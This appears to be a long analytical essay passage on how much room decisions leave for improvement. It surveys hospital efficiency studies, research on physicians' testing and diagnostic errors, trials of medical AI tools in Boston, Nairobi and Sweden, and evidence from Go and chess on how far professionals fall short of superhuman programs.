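Driverless trucks have only recently begun operating on highways. In spring 2025, Aurora started hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the driver's seat, then put an observer back in it at the truck maker's request. By then, Kodiak's trucks were already running without drivers on private oilfield roads in Texas. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that at the end of October 2026 Kodiak had an agreement for 75 trucks and a new freight lane in Texas, but was still only planning its driverless launch on highways.

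## How much do doctors' decisions fall short?

Economists have scored hospitals with the same frontier methods they use on farms. Hollingsworth (2008) reviewed 317 such studies of health care in *The measurement of efficiency and productivity of health care delivery*. The 59 that covered US hospitals gave an average score of 82.6%, according to *Efficiency and profitability in US not-for-profit hospitals* (Rosko, Al-Amin and Tavakoli, 2020). At face value, a typical hospital wastes about a sixth of its resources. But study averages ranged from 62.9% to 92.5% in the US research that Rosko and Mutter (2008) reviewed in *Stochastic Frontier Analysis of Hospital Inefficiency*.

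Some of the apparent waste is the cost of treating sicker patients. Rosko and a colleague found in 1999 that the average efficiency score rose from 82.0% to 92.5% once they accounted for the severity and complexity of patients' illnesses, which removed more than half of the measured waste. Mutter, Rosko and Wong saw a similar effect in 1,290 urban hospitals in *Measuring Hospital Inefficiency* (2008).

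Differences in quality of care are a bigger problem for efficiency estimates. Dolezel and Sawesi (2026), in *Data-Driven Efficiency Benchmarking for Risk Mitigation*, found that US hospitals with better quality scores came out as less efficient. They put average efficiency at only 56.7% for 2018–2024, which would mean that hospitals could on average double their output. But they measured output by revenue, so a hospital that charges more looks more efficient, and they left the hospital's own staff out of the inputs.

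We could learn little about doctors' decisions from even a perfect efficiency score. Rosko and colleagues count admissions and outpatient visits as output, whether or not the patient needed them. A hospital can therefore do well by admitting healthy people at low cost, and it saves money if it sends a heart attack patient home. In a 1994 critique summarized by the blog Healthcare Economist, the economist Joseph Newhouse also objected that there is no obviously right way to combine results for different diseases into one score. Studies of single decisions, such as whether to order a test, provide better evidence.

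### The missing test results

Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients and tests 30 of them for a heart attack, and four test positive. Nobody knows what the test would have shown for the other 970. A computer model trained on the 30 results might rate one of the untested patients as high-risk, but the doctor may have skipped the test because the patient looked well and had a normal heart tracing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for the cases someone selected.

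Comparing doctors with a model that lacks information they had can make them look much worse than they are. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to predict the results of heart attack tests. The data they set aside to check it included 266 positive tests. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would have found another 2,738, which the researchers considered implausible. When they added the heart tracings that doctors had seen, the estimated risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients.

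### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked US hospital from 2010 to 2015. Their model used up to 16,405 facts about each patient, all available when the visit began. Doctors tested 2.9% of patients for a blockage in the heart's arteries, using either a stress test or catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries. About 15% of those tested were then treated for a blockage.

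Over-testing was easy to establish because every tested patient has a result. Testing cost $1.35 million per year of life saved among the fifth of tested patients the model rated least at risk, compared with $46,000 among the riskiest fifth. Overall, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for what is worth paying.

The researchers looked for under-testing by checking what happened to untested patients after they went home. If the doctors had been right to skip the test, few of these patients should have had heart trouble soon afterwards. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis within 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test at a risk of 2%. This group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, but the rate was also above 2% in several larger groups.

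Among high-risk patients who had neither the test nor a heart tracing, 4.3% had one of these events, which is twice the guideline limit. Doctors who recognized the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would still have ordered a tracing, which is cheap and harmless, so frailty is unlikely to explain why these patients went untested. The 4.3% rate is lower than the rate for all high-risk untested patients, so the doctors did have information that the model lacked.

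The best evidence comes from a natural experiment, which doesn't require guessing what untested patients' results would have been. Some shifts at the hospital tested more patients than others, and patients don't choose which shift is on duty when they fall ill. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to patients' health. But among high-risk patients, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points (about a third) less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least.

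In a cautious simulation of better choices, the hospital would do 47% fewer tests, and 29% of the tests it did would be for patients doctors now overlook. The cost per year of life saved would fall from about $90,000 to $59,000, so each dollar would buy about 50% more life. That gain is far larger than the few percent that seemed possible in trucking, but it comes from one decision that affects few patients. The high-risk group is probably no more than 3% of emergency visits, so even the full 2.5-point reduction in its death rate would prevent fewer than ten deaths per 10,000 visits.

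Doctors' errors seem to come partly from using too few facts. The model that best predicted doctors' choices used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Computers are clearly better than people at weighing hundreds of weak clues at once. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the facts they used, but they gave too much to chest pain, the textbook symptom. Most doctors seem to share this mistake, so it is part of the gap to the feasible optimum.

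### Scanning for blood clots in the lungs

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. It covered 1.9 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly serves people over 65. Doctors scanned 3.8% of the patients, and 6.9% of the scans were positive.

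The researchers assumed that each doctor orders a scan when a patient's risk of a clot seems to exceed a personal threshold. They could estimate that threshold from the patients a doctor only just decided to scan. If 5% of those patients had a clot, the doctor's threshold was about 5%. The researchers could then ask whether the threshold was too low, and separately whether doctors were scanning the wrong people.

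Whether the threshold is too low depends on how often a scan wrongly shows a clot, because patients who get a false alarm are given blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers found only one estimate of this rate, 4%.

| False alarms among patients without a clot | Lowest risk that justifies a scan | Doctors who scan too much |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.2% | 84% |
| 3% | 5.0% | 67% |
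| None | 1.5% | 10% |

The claim that most doctors scan too much therefore depends on one uncertain number. A 4% rate would also mean more than half of positive scans were false alarms.

Scanning the wrong people was the bigger mistake. Doctors gave too little weight to cancer, earlier clots and recent hospital stays, even though some of these are on a popular checklist for clot risk. They gave too much weight to lung and heart conditions that cause symptoms similar to those of a clot. They also scanned Black patients less often than others, even though Black patients had a higher risk. Abaluck and colleagues estimated that weighting these factors correctly would more than triple the net benefit of scanning, mostly by finding clots that doctors now miss.

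A very inefficient decision can still cost little per patient. The gain averages about $19 a visit across all the emergency visits in the data. This assumes a life is worth $1 million, and the gain would be much larger at the roughly $10 million that US agencies often use.

The estimate also depends on how Abaluck and colleagues handled the selective labels problem. They had no scan results for patients whom doctors did not test, so they inferred those patients' risk from the patients who were scanned. This required assuming that the information doctors had but the insurance records lacked followed a regular pattern. The results held up when they relaxed parts of this assumption, but the heart tracings in the other study show how much a record can leave out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results for untested patients are therefore stronger evidence of under-testing.

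*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020), by Abaluck, Agha, David Chan and others, is a study of veterans with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Guidelines tell doctors to add up points for risk factors such as age, diabetes and an earlier stroke, and to prescribe blood thinners if the total is high enough. To learn which patients benefit, the team used data from randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so doctors' choices can't distort the results. They estimated that following the guidelines strictly would prevent nearly a quarter more strokes than current practice. That improvement wouldn't require superhuman ability, because the score can be worked out by hand.

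### Radiologists and hospitals

Doctors also differ in skill. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu compared how radiologists in the US veterans' health system read chest X-rays for pneumonia. They couldn't check every reading, but patients with untreated pneumonia often come back, so they counted a miss when a radiologist read an X-ray as clear and the patient received a pneumonia diagnosis within the next ten days. They compared radiologists at the same hospital, where the next X-ray usually goes to whoever is free, so each should see a similar mix of patients.

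Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu concluded that less skilled radiologists compensate by diagnosing pneumonia whenever they are in doubt, but still miss more of it. Differences in skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows. A radiologist among the worst (at the 90th percentile for misses) missed pneumonia in about 1.8% of patients, compared with 0.2% for one among the best. An AI system that only matched the best radiologists could therefore prevent many of the misses, though in fewer than 2% of patients.

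Hospitals can misjudge how good they are at a treatment. *Identifying Sources of Inefficiency in Healthcare* (Amitabh Chandra and Douglas Staiger, 2020) studied treatment to reopen blocked arteries after a heart attack. A hospital that uses the treatment a lot may be good at it, in which case its patients should gain more than similar patients elsewhere. If it has overestimated its skill, the borderline patients it treats will gain little or nothing.

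Both were common. Most hospitals overused the treatment, partly because they misjudged how good they were at it, and choosing the right patients would have raised its total benefit by 44%. To deal with selective labels, Chandra and Staiger used unusually detailed medical charts to compare treated and untreated patients whose charts looked alike. This works only if the charts recorded everything important that the doctors saw. The charts also date from the mid-1990s, and heart attack care has changed a lot since then.

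The more recent *Productivity Variation and Input Misallocation* (Chandra, Colla and Skinner, 2023) reached a similar conclusion. It tested whether hospitals overuse ineffective types of care and underuse effective ones. Using data on 1.6 million Medicare patients with heart attacks, it rejected the hypothesis that hospitals spend their money efficiently.

### Why competition doesn't remove the mistakes

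A trucking company that kept making errors this large would probably go bankrupt. Hospitals face much weaker pressure. In the data that Rosko and colleagues used, the hospital market in the average hospital's county was about as concentrated as a market with three equal competitors. Medicare and Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, account for more than 40% of payments to hospitals, and hospitals can't win these patients by charging less. Most US community hospitals are not-for-profit, so they have no shareholders to demand higher profits.

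More efficient hospitals are more profitable, but not by much. Rosko and colleagues found that a hospital with an efficiency score ten points higher had an operating margin about 2.2 percentage points higher. By comparison, cutting costs by 10% with revenue unchanged would raise the margin by almost ten percentage points. Either hospitals keep only part of what they save, or the scores are a poor measure of efficiency.

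The doctor who makes the decision has even less at stake financially. Abaluck and colleagues note that emergency doctors receive no direct payment for ordering a scan. They may also never learn that they missed a clot, because the patient may go to another hospital or die at home. In 2008, the US Surgeon General's office estimated from autopsies that about half of all cases go undiagnosed. Doctors do seem to learn something from experience, since Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that those with more years of practice matched their testing more closely to patients' risk.

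Patients can't do much to push doctors toward better decisions. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that medical care differs from most goods because the buyer knows much less than the seller. Someone having a heart attack also can't shop around. Quality still has some effect on where patients go. Chandra, Syverson and two colleagues found in 2016 that hospitals with better survival rates tended to have more patients and to grow faster. But this competition is between hospitals, and it is hard to see how it would correct a doctor who puts slightly too much weight on chest pain.

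### How many people do diagnostic errors harm?

The best-known estimate is that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. David Newman-Toker of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues published it in 2023. The total consists of 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities, and its plausible range is 598,000 to just over a million. They multiplied the number of new cases of each major dangerous disease by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, then by the share of those errors that cause serious harm. They then scaled up the result to cover other diseases. An error at any step affects the total.

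An earlier report from much of the same team shows how uncertain such figures can be. That report, written for a federal agency in 2022, estimated that misdiagnosis in emergency departments leads to about 250,000 deaths a year. Emergency physicians objected that the death rate came from a Canadian study of 503 patients, one of whom had died after a misdiagnosis. One death in 503 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90, which would mean between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths across some 130 million emergency visits a year.

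Researchers who review the records of patients who died in hospital usually get much lower numbers. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues (2020) combined such studies and estimated that errors of every type cause about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year in the US. Only about 7,000 of those patients would otherwise have been expected to live more than three months. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024) judged that diagnostic errors had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths they reviewed at 29 academic hospitals. If that rate held nationally, diagnostic errors would contribute to about 47,000 of the roughly 715,000 annual hospital deaths that Rodwin's team assumed.

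The disagreement is partly about what to count. Hospital reviews leave out patients who die at home, such as someone whose doctor missed a lung tumor two years earlier. But an error that contributed to a death did not necessarily cause it, because many of these patients were already very ill. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked doctors in 2001 to review 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals. The reviewers thought that better care might have prevented almost a quarter of the deaths, but that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good mental condition with better care. Perfect diagnosis would probably prevent well under 371,000 deaths, but the hospital reviews are too narrow to show how far under.

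### The limit set by existing treatments

These estimates also suggest roughly how much longer people would live if doctors made no diagnostic errors. If perfect diagnosis prevented a tenth of the roughly 3.1 million American deaths each year, and each person saved lived another ten years, life expectancy would rise by about one year. The ten years is a guess, and probably too high for patients already in hospital.

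| Deaths prevented per year | Source of the estimate | Gain in life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 371,000 | Newman-Toker and colleagues | 1.2 years |
| 47,000 | Auerbach and colleagues, scaled up | 8 weeks |
| 22,000 | Rodwin and colleagues | 4 weeks |

Perfect diagnosis would also prevent many disabilities, which life expectancy doesn't capture. But the largest gain in the table is smaller than what new and better medicine has recently added. Jason Buxbaum and colleagues (2020) estimated that US life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. They attributed 35% of the gain to drugs and 13% to other medical care, about 1.6 years in total, and 44% to public health measures.

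Doctors could improve more than their diagnoses. In 1994, John Bunker and colleagues estimated the value of all medical care by adding up the benefits of individual treatments and preventive services. They credited medicine with about five years of American life expectancy, and thought that giving the same care to everyone who could benefit might add roughly another one and a half to two years. That would lengthen the average life by 2% to 3%. Doctors alone couldn't have achieved all of this gain, because some patients couldn't afford care or didn't take their pills. Medicine can do more now than it could in 1994, so the value of using it perfectly may have grown.

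A correct diagnosis helps only as much as the treatment that follows it, which limits the gain from better decisions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed, based on clinical trials, that opening a blocked artery promptly reduces the harm from the blockage by 25%. On that assumption, patients would still suffer most of the harm even if a system recognized every heart attack on arrival at the hospital. An untreated small clot in the lung kills about 2.5% of patients within three months, so doctors would have to find at least 40 such clots to save one life. Even a flawless diagnosis changes little for most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer or Alzheimer's disease, who would benefit far more from a new drug.

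## What have trials of AI in medicine shown?

Some trials of medical AI count correct diagnoses on written cases, others rate the decisions clinicians make with real patients, and a few check whether the patients end up healthier. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes a trade-off between these measures. A better diagnosis is easier to attribute to the AI than a lower death rate, which depends on many other things. AI has easily beaten doctors on written cases and somewhat improved decisions in clinics, but the two large randomized trials described below found no clear gain in patients' health.

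### Written cases

Microsoft has reported one of the largest gaps between AI and doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests, which cost money, before naming one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention.

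Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs, and one checks the others' work. The table compares MAI-DxO with 21 doctors and two OpenAI models working alone.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
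| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a budget, MAI-DxO got four times as many cases right as the doctors and spent less, so it didn't get more cases right just by ordering more tests. This is decision headroom, because MAI-DxO could ask for the same information as the doctors but made better choices about what to ask for and what to conclude.

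But the doctors were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. They also could not consult colleagues or look anything up, because Microsoft worried that they would find the published cases online. In the version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026, the comparison group could use references. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the results, puts these doctors at about 36% and MAI-DxO at about 83%. That gap of about 47 percentage points is smaller than before but still very large.

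The same article describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO ordered a vitamin C test because the patient had once had stomach bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit, and it diagnosed scurvy.

The test of MAI-DxO included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm. In ordinary practice, a doctor who suspected scurvy in every patient with weak legs would nearly always be wrong.

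*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors read the same notes from three stages of each visit and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or a very close one.

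| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead over the better doctor shrank from nine patients on arrival to two on admission, so it helped most when there was little information. The doctors worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can see how ill someone looks. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often more about who needs treatment first and who can go home than about naming the disease.

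An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), made a stronger claim in its title than the published version does. The Boston and Microsoft studies show that AI could often give a generalist better advice than another generalist would. They don't show that it beats the best human experts, because neither compared it with specialists in each patient's disease. Both studies tested models that are now old.

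### Why doctors with AI can do worse than AI alone

In an earlier experiment that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison, doctors who could use GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone, even though they could have copied its answers. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could use it scored 76%, and doctors with ordinary references scored 74%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem among radiologists. Showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent of that judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray.

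A made-up example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by five. The chance of pneumonia is then 36%. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, but a radiologist who multiplies the odds by five again because of the warning will put the chance at 74%.

Doctors can also trust AI too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on skin conditions without warning them that some of the AI's answers and citations were wrong. The AI made the doctors more accurate overall but led them to accept some of its mistakes. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes another trial, in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making their diagnoses more accurate.

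The AI may also not get the facts it needs. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public written medical scenarios. Older language models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji stresses that working clinicians need the core skill of reaching a diagnosis from unstructured and incomplete information. Written cases skip much of that work because someone has already collected the facts.

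### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI assistant called AI Consult with real patients. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if all seems well, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

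*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent doctors then graded a sample of the visit notes. The relative reductions below come from the study, and the error rates are calculated from its other figures.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
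|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Clinicians had to learn to use the tool. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only about 6%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how many red alerts they had left unresolved.

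Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care, because the graders saw only the notes and clinicians with AI wrote longer ones. Two doctors grading the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason for caution.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better than the others. Penda reached about 40% of the patients by phone eight days later. In the AI group, 3.8% of those reached were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

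In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a second randomized study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, this time designed to measure patients' health. They followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days and asked experts to judge whether treatment had failed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, they estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment mattered because patients treated with and without AI were unevenly spread across clinics, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort the simple comparison. One clinic, for example, contributed 585 patients without AI and only 90 with it. Neither the simple nor the adjusted result was statistically significant. The best estimate was five fewer failures per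 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment rarely failed even without AI, so perfect decisions could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The number they could actually have prevented is lower, because some of those patients would have stayed ill whatever the clinician did.

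Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The experts judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified 72% of the time. A better model would probably catch more errors, but that wouldn't help if clinicians kept ignoring good advice.

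Penda may also have had less room to improve than other clinics, because it had already made large gains without AI by catching up with known good practice. In 2019–2020 it added simple reminders for common conditions to its record system, alongside other efforts to improve care. Within a year, its clinicians went from following national guidelines 40% of the time, which was the national norm, to following them over 90% of the time.

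A small average benefit can include large benefits for some patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Such cases are too rare to show up in a trial of this size, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. The language model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

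### Screening for breast cancer

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group of Sweden's MASAI trial, the system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for more than 105,000 women.

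The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next one due. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts. The table's figures for cancers found at screening are calculated from those counts and the published detection rates.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
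| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI clearly helped radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this effect is much less certain, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI was not much worse than the usual method.

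Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about as many. Even a 35% reduction would mean only about 33 fewer. So many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may save a woman's life, but it may also lead to treatment she never needed. Only longer follow-up could show how many lives the extra detection saves.

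The saving in labor is clearer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This gain doesn't count as decision headroom, but it could matter more to a health service short of radiologists. It also fits Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that dividing cases between AI and radiologists would often be better than having them judge every case together. MASAI only partly divided the work this way, since a radiologist still read every scan.

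### From fewer errors to better health

A large reduction in diagnostic errors can improve health only slightly, because several other things also have to go right. The table illustrates this with 10,000 clinic visits. The 35% error rate is similar to Penda's, but the other numbers are made up.

| Step | Assumed share | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error | 35% | 3,500 |
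| AI prevents the error | 50% | 1,750 |
| The error would have affected the patient's health | 20% | 350 |
| Doctors can treat the condition | 50% | 175 |
| The patient gets the treatment and follows it | 60% | 105 |
| The treatment prevents a bad outcome | 25% | 26 |

AI halves the error rate here, but that spares only 26 patients in 10,000 (about 0.3%) a bad outcome. Preventing every error would only double that number. If 90% of patients followed their treatment instead of 60%, another 13 would benefit without any further improvement in diagnosis.

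The Nairobi studies support the idea that many errors make little difference, at least in the short run. The graders found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, but more than 95% of the patients Penda reached said they felt better about a week later. Most common infections clear up even if the clinician misdiagnoses them. However, a week is too short to reveal the harm from missing a slowly developing disease such as diabetes.

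Patients also drop out between diagnosis and treatment. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians newly diagnosed 285 adults with high blood pressure, but only 59 (21%) started treatment. Some of the others may have been right to wait, because doctors often confirm high blood pressure with repeat readings before treating it. Of 3,025 adults whom clinicians classed as at risk of diabetes, only 166 (5%) had a test. AI had no detectable effect on either starting treatment or testing for diabetes.

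Preventing diagnostic errors helps more patients when the disease is dangerous and treatable. Suppose that 80% of the errors would have affected the patient's health, doctors can treat 80% of those conditions, and 90% of the patients get the treatment and follow it. If treatment prevents a bad outcome in a quarter of those patients, preventing 100 errors spares about 14 patients, compared with 1.5 in the first example. An AI system that caught a few more heart attacks could therefore do more good than one that corrected many minor diagnoses, even if its overall error rate was higher.

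## Can a superhuman system go beyond the best human?

Comparing farms, carriers or hospitals can show how far most of them are from the best, but not how much the best could still improve. We can measure that room for improvement in Go and chess, because computer programs now play both games far better than any person and can grade every move a person makes. Professional Go is also about as mature and competitive as a profession can be. Players study for years, learn the result of every game, and face rivals who punish their mistakes.

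### How far professionals were from the best move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In 2017, other developers released free superhuman programs that anyone could study with.

Researchers grade a player's move by having a program pick its own move in the same position and estimate the player's chance of winning after each move. If that chance is 52% after the program's move and 49% after the player's, the player's move lost 3 percentage points.

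In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) graded 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals this way. The average loss was 3.49 points, but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) graded an average of 30 moves from each of 24,973 major games. Players lost 2.47 points a move before they could study with the programs, and about 0.76 points (31%) less afterwards. Professionals can't use a program during a match, so they must have learned to play better.

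In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply once superhuman programs appeared. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points, and moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before improved by 1.1.

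Professionals in 2015 were not close to the limit of how well they could play, even though decades of fierce competition had barely improved their play. An observer could have mistaken that lack of progress for a sign that they were, and the same mistake is possible in farming or trucking. A mature profession may stop improving because its members have found the best decisions or because they are all stuck with the same habits.

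Watching a better player wasn't enough to break those habits. The Korean professionals hardly improved after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see only its moves. They improved after October 2017, when they could try their own ideas on a program and see how each one changed the chance of winning. Players doing military service, who had little access to the programs, did not improve. The gains were limited to roughly the first 50 moves. From there to about move 140, professionals were no closer to the program than before, perhaps because positions in the middle of a game differ too much for lessons to carry over. A player would have to let the program choose the moves to close that part of the gap.

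Elite chess players improved more gradually. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analyzed 11.6 million decisions from 1985 to 2021 and found mostly steady progress, with no jump when neural-network engines arrived. By then top players had trained with very strong engines for well over a decade, so they may already have learned most of what they could.

### From small losses to certain defeat

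Losses of two or three points a move add up over a professional game, which lasts 216 moves on average, or 108 for each player. Between two humans, most of the losses cancel out. In the Korean data, the eventual winners lost 3.43 points a move and the losers 3.88. Over the first 150 moves, 75 by each player, that difference of 0.45 points comes to about 34, enough to take the winner from a 50% chance to 84%.

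A superhuman program makes almost no mistakes that would let its opponent recover, so a player who starts with a 50% chance of winning and loses 2.47 percentage points a move has no chance left after about 20 moves. With the improvement that Choi and colleagues measured, the player lasts about 29 moves. In practice the losses get smaller as the position becomes hopeless, but the program has still effectively won long before the game ends.

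In Go and chess, programs are also rated far above the best humans. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The Elo scale converts rating differences into expected results, and with this difference the best human would win about one game in 1,600. In chess, the free engine Stockfish is rated about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. Bilalić and colleagues put Stockfish's chance of winning at about 99.9%, though the standard Elo formula gives it an expected score of 98%, counting a draw as half a win.

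The same arithmetic applies to any contest with many decisions. Suppose one rival's decisions are better than the other's by an average of d each, and luck makes the difference on any one decision vary with a standard deviation of s. After n decisions, the better rival leads by nd on average, while luck has a standard deviation of only s√n. The chance that the better rival is ahead is therefore

Φ(√n × d/s)

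where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve. If d is a tenth of s, the results are as follows.

| Decisions | Chance that the better rival is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The average advantage per decision is the same in every row. An AI that wins 99.9% of the time may therefore make only slightly better decisions, and we can learn little from its win rate about how much value it adds.

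Business resembles Go when a small lead wins everything. Suppose two trucking companies bid for the same contracts, and customers always take the lower price. A company with 2% lower costs could win nearly all the contracts and bankrupt its rival, because truckload carriers have almost no profit margin to give up. But moving the freight would cost only about 2% less. Corn growing is different because one grower's better decisions don't reduce another's harvest, and most small errors lose little money because profit changes little near the best choice.

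### The case that experts are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games are a misleading guide to what AI can do elsewhere. They say that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, but that speed matters little in most other work. In many fields, they think, outcomes are so random that there is a high "irreducible error", and trained people are already close to that limit. They made two testable predictions. AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

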